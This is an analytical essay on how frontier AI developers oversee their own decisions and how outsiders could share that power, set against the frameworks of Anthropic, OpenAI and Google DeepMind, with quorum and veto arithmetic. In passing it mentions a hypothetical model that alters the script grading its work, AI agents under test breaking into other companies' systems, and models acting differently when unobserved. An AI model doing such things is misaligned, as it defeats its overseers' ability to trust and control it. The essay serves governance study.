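# Single-owner and multi-stakeholder oversight of frontier AI development

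## What does it mean for oversight of AI development to have one owner or several?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI systems. Each must repeatedly decide whether a new system is safe enough to build, use and sell. Oversight of AI development means checking those decisions. In single-owner oversight, the company alone gathers the evidence, judges it and decides whether to proceed. In multi-stakeholder oversight, parties outside the company's management hold a defined share of the power to see the evidence, judge it or stop the work.

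A company knows its own systems far better than outsiders do, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but it has an interest in a favourable verdict when it oversees itself. Multi-stakeholder oversight can include outsiders without that conflict of interest, but they often cannot see enough to assess the risk.

### Developers, internal deployment and safety frameworks

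Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose AI system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so the systems that qualify change over time. A frontier AI developer is then a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A company that only builds someone else's model into its product does not qualify.

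California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The two definitions probably cover much the same companies today, but that could change. A model that matched the leading ones while staying below the computing threshold would be frontier AI under Brundage and colleagues' definition but not under the California law, at least until the legislature changed the threshold.

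Internal deployment is harder to define. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words but excludes tools still under construction, so a tool counts only once it performs tasks for the company.

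*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "exclusively" in the definition of internal deployment because it leaves out a model that a company sells to the public and also uses on its own safety-critical work. The paper instead counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This test seems more useful for oversight, since releasing a model to customers does not end its access to the training code. The months before release raise a separate problem, because nobody outside the company can examine the model. To cover both cases, internal deployment can be defined as a developer's use of an AI system in its own work, often before any public release.

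(The legal vocabulary can mislead here. In the California law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a system that only its developer uses is never deployed at all. The statute reaches such systems through separate provisions on "internal use".)

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes as voluntary. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing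 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

### Why the question became pressing

Developers tend to use their strongest systems themselves before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It adds that staff also seem to have had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 before the public did. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of the model's development. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

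That last figure partly explains the habit. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a system that does part of their work helps its owner build the next system sooner, and the leading company gains the most. They expect developers to keep some of their best systems internal, possibly for as long as they run them. This is a forecast, but even the weaker claim that developers use systems internally first raises the question of who checks that use.

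Once a product is on the market, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper note that a system used only internally gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The internal version may also be less restrained. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to read proprietary code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot would have. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols before they test.

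Governments see a little more than the public does, though not much. Kwon and Casper compared four laws and bills as they stood in January 2026:

- The European Union's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for systems built solely for scientific research.
- The California law and New York's RAISE Act cover extensive internal use, and neither defines "extensively".
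- A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after external release.

Even where a law applies, it gives the government limited information. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the developer's assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months, but not the underlying data. The issue became more urgent to the public after AI agents under test broke into other companies' live systems in 2026.

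### The decisions that need oversight

Four kinds of decision matter most: starting or enlarging a training run, using a model internally, releasing it, and weakening a safety rule.

Outsiders have the least control over training, the earliest stage. The California law calls for a developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law's list of what a framework must cover doesn't include a similar review at the start of a training run. Much is already settled by the time a model is released. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on institutional control of AI, describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

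The decision to use a model internally is the easiest to miss, because it may never happen at one identifiable moment. A few researchers try a model, then a department adopts it, then someone connects it to the system that launches experiments. Developers can also keep retraining an internal model without ever naming a new version. Anthropic addresses part of this problem retrospectively, in risk reports it publishes every three to six months. These discuss decisions to deploy certain higher-risk models internally since the previous report, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

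Release is the decision in AI development that has a specific date. By that date, a large developer in California has to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators took part.

Changing a safety rule is as much a decision about risk as releasing a model, and the people whom a rule constrains are often the people who can rewrite it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace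 and the world may end up less safe.

Most revisions are smaller. By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions, five of them that year, and Anthropic described the two edits in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance. Somebody has to judge which edits are clarifications. Under the California law, a large developer must publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification, but does not need anyone's approval to make it.

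### Detecting, judging, stopping and answering

Oversight covers several jobs, and a party can hold one without the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and being accountable if they fail to. This definition implies four functions.

Detecting a problem means noticing that something is wrong, and judging it means deciding how serious it is and whether the plan should change. The first happens without the second more often than one might expect. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Stopping requires stop authority, which is the power to halt the work rather than only recommend a halt. To be of any use, the halt must come before an irreversible step. Answering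 for the decision means explaining it afterwards and bearing consequences if it was a bad one. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between these two parts. A written record with a name on it makes someone answerable, but accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished training a model, and its research division wants the model to write and run experiments on the company's own computers, including experiments for the next model. In a test, the model sometimes alters the script that grades its work.

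With one owner, the company's safety staff run the test and find the fault. A group of managers reviews the result and concludes that the fault is rare and that monitoring will catch it. The chief executive, who could withhold access, grants it. If the model later corrupts a training run, the chief executive explains this to the board. Even if a dozen people take part and some are sceptical, the oversight has a single owner, because everyone with a say works for the company and relies on evidence the company produced.

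Several parties could share oversight in the same case. An outside testing organisation gets access to the model and finds the fault with its own tests. A panel of company staff and independent experts judges how serious it is. A regulator can keep the model off the company's computers until the panel is satisfied. A named executive signs the decision and answers for it to the regulator, which can impose a fine. Each of these four changes could happen without the other three. For example, a company might welcome outside testers but still decide for itself how serious the fault is and whether to stop the model, so outsiders would know about the fault but have no power over what happened next.

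### Five levels of shared oversight

Arrangements can be ranked by how much power outsiders hold over a given decision.

| Level | Who detects | Who judges | Who can stop | Who answers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal review only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, to its own leadership and board |
| 2. Internal review with some evidence from outsiders | Developer and outsiders | Developer | Developer | As at level 1 |
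| 3. Outside review with published findings | Developer and outsiders | Each separately, with the outsiders' view in public | Developer | Developer, also to a public that can read the findings |
| 4. An outside party with stop authority | Developer and outsiders | Each separately | Developer or the outside party | Developer for proceeding, the outside party for how it uses its power |
| 5. A joint decision | Developer and outsiders | All parties together | Any party, by withholding approval | Every party that approved |

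The ranking measures power, and a higher number does not by itself mean a safer system. Each level applies to a decision rather than a company, since a developer can publish an outside review of a release but let nobody see how it decided to start the training run.

Level 2 and level 3 differ in who controls publication. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive nearly the same access as an employee and would publish the results of its risk assessments. That arrangement fits level 3. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before, which puts those reviews nearer to level 2 for as long as Anthropic keeps that right.

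The levels in the table above don't measure depth of access, so a shallow review is at level 3 if it is made public, while a thorough one that is not is at level 2. Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale for depth, the AI Assurance Levels, which run from 1 to 4 and grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Depth was also at issue when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

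At level 4 an outsider gains the power to stop something, which publication cannot give. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that at most AI laboratories an outsider could ask, warn or publish, but could not stop anything. They model the missing power on that of a bank supervisor, who can start by asking a question and go as far as freezing a product. They argue that a contract could create such a power over an AI developer, but think it would need a law to last.

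With stop authority (level 4), work goes ahead unless the outsider objects, whereas in a joint decision (level 5) it waits until the outsider agrees. A rocket launch works the second way, since every station must report that it is ready. Anthropic's policy includes a similar step in the company's own governance. When a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other developers' systems pose risks anyway, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the risk report without explicit agreement from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Whether this counts as a level 5 joint decision depends on how independent those two bodies are of management.

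## How do AI developers review their own decisions?

When a developer oversees its own decision about a risky model, staff test the model and write an assessment, colleagues look for weaknesses in the assessment, and an executive decides. The board of directors has some power over the outcome, but how much varies by company.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that safety frameworks share. Accountability here means some internal and external oversight of whether the company carries out its policy. The frameworks differ in who can overrule whom, which matters most when people inside the company disagree.

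### Anthropic

Anthropic bases its approval process on a risk report that covers all of its public models and some internal ones. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then review the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic says it will usually ask trusted outsiders to review it too.

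The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the development or deployment plans based on it can proceed. Then they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust normally receive a decision that the executives have already made. They also receive the criticism, which makes it harder for an executive to hide a serious objection. But the policy doesn't set a waiting period in which either body could object before the plans go ahead.

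Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if its case depends heavily on a comparison with competitors. This extra step makes sense because any developer could argue that its models add little to the danger that others create anyway, and if every developer argued this, none would stop. Anthropic must also report how its models and protections compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

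The weak point of this requirement is the condition that triggers it. Anthropic needs the extra approval only if the comparison "plays a major role" in the decision. The policy leaves judgement calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer presumably has a large say in whether anyone else must approve the decision.

One officer approves individual decisions about models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for the policy and receives reports of violations. This makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it also means that one person's misreading of the policy could go uncorrected at every stage. The board provides some check because the officer and the chief executive can change the policy only with its approval, after it consults the Trust.

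Anthropic also does not need a new risk report for each model. It may release or start using a model between two reports, in which case the officer approves the decision based on whatever risk assessment exists. Suppose the research division asked between reports to use the model from the earlier example, which sometimes alters the script that grades its work. The board might learn of the decision only afterwards, from the next report or from the separate analysis that Anthropic promises for riskier internal models. The Trust could hear sooner, because Anthropic has committed to brief it regularly on training, test results and protections.

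Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes the company's review process before internal deployment, which the company's policy doesn't spell out. The report also includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude's review could catch errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude models are trustworthy.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the same unredacted final risk report as the executives. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it. Anthropic now gives that larger group a minimally redacted version because it considers some facts important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to spread through a growing company. It expects employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something essential. The policy has no rule for choosing these employees, though a group from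 across the company would probably be a better check than one made up entirely of people who worked on the model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more explicitly. Version 2 of its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to AI agents that it uses only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems.

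The chain has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat without precedent. The group can ask for deeper research first, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
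3. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the protections inadequate and propose other conditions.
4. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts the remaining risk or refuses it.

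The advisory group has no veto. The framework states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. A chief executive who found the group too cautious could overrule it or replace its members when their terms end.

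The group does have some influence, because OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored the group would therefore leave evidence that colleagues could find.

The board and its Safety and Security Committee sit above the chief executive. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is a broader written power than Anthropic's policy gives its board over an ordinary risk report, though in practice any company's board has some hold over management, whatever the safety framework provides. But decisions don't need the committee's approval in advance, and reversing one is less useful once a model has already done damage on the company's own computers.

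Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they amend their policies. Anthropic needs its board's approval. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed amendment and leadership decides, as it does on releases, unless the board intervenes.

OpenAI wrote a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. It is OpenAI's official framework under the California law and a public summary of the one it needs under the European Union's code of practice. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations feed into that justification. The California duty to follow a published framework applies to this document, so OpenAI might not break the law if it broke a rule that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

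Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its main policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### The unfinished rewrite of OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* did not specify what protections a model would need at the Critical threshold, its most dangerous level. If a model reached that threshold, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI had no such models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

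OpenAI had not yet rewritten its safety framework when it determined, in August 2026, that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had only imagined before. OpenAI also promised stronger monitoring throughout development and earlier use of safeguards.

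Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold under the *Preparedness Framework*. That post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI seems to have supplied at least part of the missing standard in an announcement.

OpenAI does not appear to have released the rewritten framework by 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. That document covers protections during research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the document also describes the use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These may be better rules than the old ones, but for now an employee who wants to know whether OpenAI followed its own procedure for a Critical model has to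 piece that procedure together from a 2025 framework and several later posts.

### Google DeepMind

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company has since revised, staff develop protections for a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability and write a safety case for it. The model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework lists Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council as examples of such bodies.

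A committee is less exposed than a chief executive to one person's bad judgement. But the framework names these councils only as examples and doesn't specify which of them must approve a given release, so it would be harder to establish afterwards who was responsible for it. All three councils also belong to the same corporate group, so this is single-owner oversight, as at Anthropic and OpenAI.

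### Who should write the assessment?

Sound approval decisions depend on good risk assessments, and in 2026 OpenAI changed who writes its assessments. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over this work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity.

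OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides seem to agree that different people now handle different risks, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

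The critical reading is that nobody now sees all the risks together. One specialist may judge a model's hacking skill manageable and another may judge its AI research skill manageable, even though the combination should worry them both. Regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could also hold the old team responsible if an assessment went wrong. The Next Web counts it as the third safety team OpenAI has disbanded, and notes that the company was preparing to go public and wanted to look lean.

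There is also a good argument for the change. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better and hear about its faults earlier. Other security organisations have reorganised this way and called it an improvement. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra in August, after the reported breakup, so somebody there could still stop a model.

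The "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes across industries, divides responsibility for risk within an organization. The first line is the people who build and run a product and handle its risks every day. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the first but still answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board.

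Moving risk specialists closer to engineers doesn't weaken the second line of defence if they keep a separate chain of command, so that the manager who wants the release doesn't also decide their pay and promotion. OpenAI says its specialists report to the head of safety, which should help protect their independence. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI moved safety back into research in July, so the head of safety may report to the people whose work she checks.

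The *Preparedness Framework* gave the Preparedness team no vote, so the formal approval chain could stay the same after the change. The Safety Advisory Group still makes the recommendation and the chief executive still decides, but they may have a less complete assessment to work from.

### Internal audit

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover the first two lines of defense at length but barely address the third. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, argues for filling this gap. Internal auditors are employees, but independent of senior management, and they report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. They check whether the company's risk management is adequate and works in practice.

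Auditors at an AI developer might check whether staff finished the dangerous-capability tests before the chief executive approved a release, whether the summary the chief executive received matched the results, and whether the monitoring described in a risk report is switched on. The auditors would not decide on the release themselves.

Schuett expects such a function to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers somewhere to go. The more accurate picture is probably the most valuable of these, because board members otherwise depend on what management sends them.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

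He also says that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, where experts still disagree about what makes a good test for dangerous behaviour. A model may be unsafe even if an auditor confirms that the company ran every test it promised.

Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it implements its policy, but doesn't specify who conducts it or who receives the result. About once a year, it also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

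In October 2024, after reviewing its own first year under the policy, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

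Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may well have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing faults that nobody outside the company could have found. Still, the company judged for itself how much its breaches mattered, and it relaxed two of the rules it had broken. An internal auditor could at least have given the board a separate opinion on whether the rules or the staff were at fault.

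### Staff who report a breach

Employees may notice a breach long before an auditor does. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name, and they can choose among recipients that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

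Anthropic promises to investigate each report, document what it finds and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes the reports Anthropic could not substantiate, so management cannot keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

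OpenAI's framework is less detailed. Any employee can raise a concern under the company's separate Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI commits to investigating and to correcting confirmed violations. In September 2026 it added a process for reporting AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Researchers report such incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This probably gets technical problems quickly to people who understand them, but it would be less help to a researcher who thinks those leaders are playing a problem down.

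### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. This is more systematic than comparing frameworks clause by clause, which is slow and relies on judgements about which clauses matter, on which people can disagree. The criteria are adapted from established principles in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and risk governance, or how a company organises responsibility for this work.

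The study scores each framework on what it commits the company to do. This is useful because legislators have begun to treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account, and vague promises are hard to enforce. But the score measures only commitments, so a company could raise it by promising an internal audit function, even if it then staffed that function badly. A company that reviews its decisions carefully but writes little down would score lower than it deserved.

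### The three chains compared

At Anthropic and OpenAI, top management holds the formal authority to stop a model. Safety staff can object, but the companies' frameworks give them no right to halt a model over the chief executive's decision. Anthropic's officer comes closest to having that right, since the policy calls for approval from both the officer and the chief executive, but it doesn't say what happens if they disagree. Management does sometimes use its power to stop. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its protections.

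The technical means to stop a system are improving faster than the rules on who may use them. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a control that can cut off output from a model in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order.

The table sets out the written rules. The column for Google DeepMind follows the February 2025 version of its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
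| Who drafts | In-house experts | Staff who test the model and its protections | Staff who develop the protections and the safety case |
| Who challenges | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | A corporate governance body |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | A corporate governance body |
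| Who is told | Board and Trust after approval; at least 200 staff in full; other staff and the public with redactions | Board's Safety and Security Committee has access; staff can request a summary; the public gets results for major releases | Not specified in comparable detail |
| Who can stop | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust where their approval is necessary | Chief executive or the person designated; the board, by reversing the decision | A corporate governance body, by rejecting the safety case |

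## What can a quorum rule achieve inside a company?

A quorum rule sets how many people, and which ones, must take part in a decision and approve it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two executives approve most decisions about risky models. Either company could require more signatures without involving outsiders. More signatures help when reviewers make different mistakes, because one can catch what another misses. They help much less when all the reviewers miss the same thing, or when the manager who wants the approval also decides what the reviewers see and whether they keep their jobs.

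### Attendance, approval, veto and the two-person rule

An attendance quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present before a vote counts. It stops a chair from holding a meeting alone, but it is weak protection. If three of five members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, two people can approve a step for all five.

Under a "k of n" approval rule, a step goes ahead if at least k of the n reviewers approve it. The rule's strictness depends on n as well as k. A rule that requires three approvals is much looser if the person seeking them can ask ten colleagues than if they can ask only five.

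A veto lets a particular person or body block a step no matter how the others vote. If approval must be unanimous, every reviewer has a veto.

A two-person rule covers an action rather than a policy decision, and requires two authorised people to take part each time. A company might use one for copying a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the company's protections.

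A rule that requires two people to access the weights together protects them much better when the company picks the second person. Suppose fifty employees have access, and each independently has a 1% chance in a given year of wanting to steal the weights. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 39%, and the chance that at least two do is about 9%. If employees can choose their partners, two thieves who find each other can still get the weights. If the company assigns partners at random and each thief gets one attempt, the chance of a theft is at most 0.5%.

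### The arithmetic of k of n

Suppose each reviewer approves a step with probability q, and the reviewers' errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that at least k of n approve is

sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Each term is the probability of exactly j approvals.

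In an invented example, five reviewers each independently approve an unsafe step with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. If three approvals are enough, the panel passes 5.8% of unsafe steps and 99.1% of safe ones. If all five must approve, it passes 0.03% of unsafe steps but only 59.0% of safe ones.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why the majority rule does well here. If each person in a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and the probability approaches certainty. In the illustration, a single reviewer passes 20% of unsafe steps, a majority of five passes 5.8%, and a majority of eleven would pass 1.2%.

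Condorcet's theorem doesn't settle how large a majority to require. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat this as a trade-off between approving bad projects and rejecting good ones. Raising k, the number of approvals required, makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. The best k depends on how common bad projects are, how much they lose compared with what good ones earn, and which error individual reviewers are more prone to. A simple majority is best if reviewers make both errors equally often and the average unscreened project breaks even. A larger majority is best if the average unscreened project loses money and reviewers are likelier to pass a bad project than to reject a good one.

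The five reviewers are more likely to approve an unsafe step than to reject a safe one. If safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three once the harm from an unsafe step exceeds about 1.4 times the benefit of a safe one. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when the harm exceeds about 51 times the benefit, or about 460 times if one proposal in ten is unsafe. Ordinary product decisions would rarely reach such a ratio, but a step that could contribute to many deaths easily might, so unanimity can be a sensible rule for the worst risks, at least as long as the reviewers' errors are independent.

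Reviewers can also vote one after another. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects that the level below approved. A five-level hierarchy approves the same projects as a unanimous committee of five, but with fewer reviews. In the illustration, an unsafe step would get 1.25 reviews on average instead of five. However, a reviewer who knows that three colleagues have already approved a step may check it less carefully, which the model leaves out.

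No finite panel of reviewers can be perfect, because complete reliability from fallible parts takes infinitely many of them, at infinite cost (Sah 1991). For an AI developer, the more immediate problem is that its reviewers' errors are probably not independent.

### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot makes several reviewers err for the same reason. All five might rely on a test that fails to reveal what the model can do, or assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

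If the illustration also includes a 10% chance that a shared blind spot makes all five reviewers approve an unsafe step, the majority rule passes 15.2% of unsafe steps, and unanimity passes 10.0%, up from 0.03%. Even fifty reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring the rate below 10%, because they all approve whenever it is present. The 10% is made up, and nobody seems to know the true figure for any AI developer. Whatever it is, any quorum of people who share the blind spot will pass at least that share of unsafe steps.

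Suppose a sixth reviewer from outside holds a veto and doesn't share the five insiders' blind spot, but misses 30% of unsafe steps, more than any insider does. Adding this reviewer to the unanimous rule still cuts the share of unsafe steps that pass from 10% to about 3%.

The table adds the assumption that the outsider, like the insiders, approves 90% of safe steps.

| Approvals needed from five insiders | Unsafe steps passed, independent errors | Unsafe steps passed, 10% blind spot | Same, with outside veto | Safe steps passed | Same, with outside veto |
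|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.2% | 70.5% | 21.2% | Nearly 100% | 90.0% |
| Three | 5.8% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Four | 0.7% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| Five | 0.03% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 59.0% | 53.1% |

A simple majority plus the outsider passes fewer unsafe steps than unanimity without the outsider (4.6% against 10.0%) and many more safe ones (89.2% against 59.0%). Once the outsider is included, requiring five internal approvals instead of four does almost nothing except block more safe steps.

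All of this depends on the outsider not sharing the blind spot. If there were an even chance that they did, perhaps because they worked from the company's own test results, unanimity plus the veto would let through about 6.5% of unsafe steps. An employee without the blind spot would be as useful as the outsider, since employment matters here only because it makes shared errors likely.

Blind spots are also hard to notice because they look like strong agreement to the people who share them. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled a police line-up. They assume that in a properly run line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased one, where the suspect somehow stands out, they assume 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the police start from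 even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The same thing happens with the five reviewers. With the blind spot included, a 5–0 vote is about six times as likely for a safe step as for an unsafe one, while a 4–1 vote is about 57 times as likely for a safe step. One objection therefore strengthens the case for safety, because it shows that the blind spot was not at work and the other four reviewers were judging for themselves.

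Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* uses this reasoning to explain an odd rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict in a capital case acquitted the accused. Dewan is concerned with capture, where somebody powerful has told the judges how to vote. A captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the accused is guilty, so unanimity is a reason to suspect capture, and a single dissent suggests that the judges were free.

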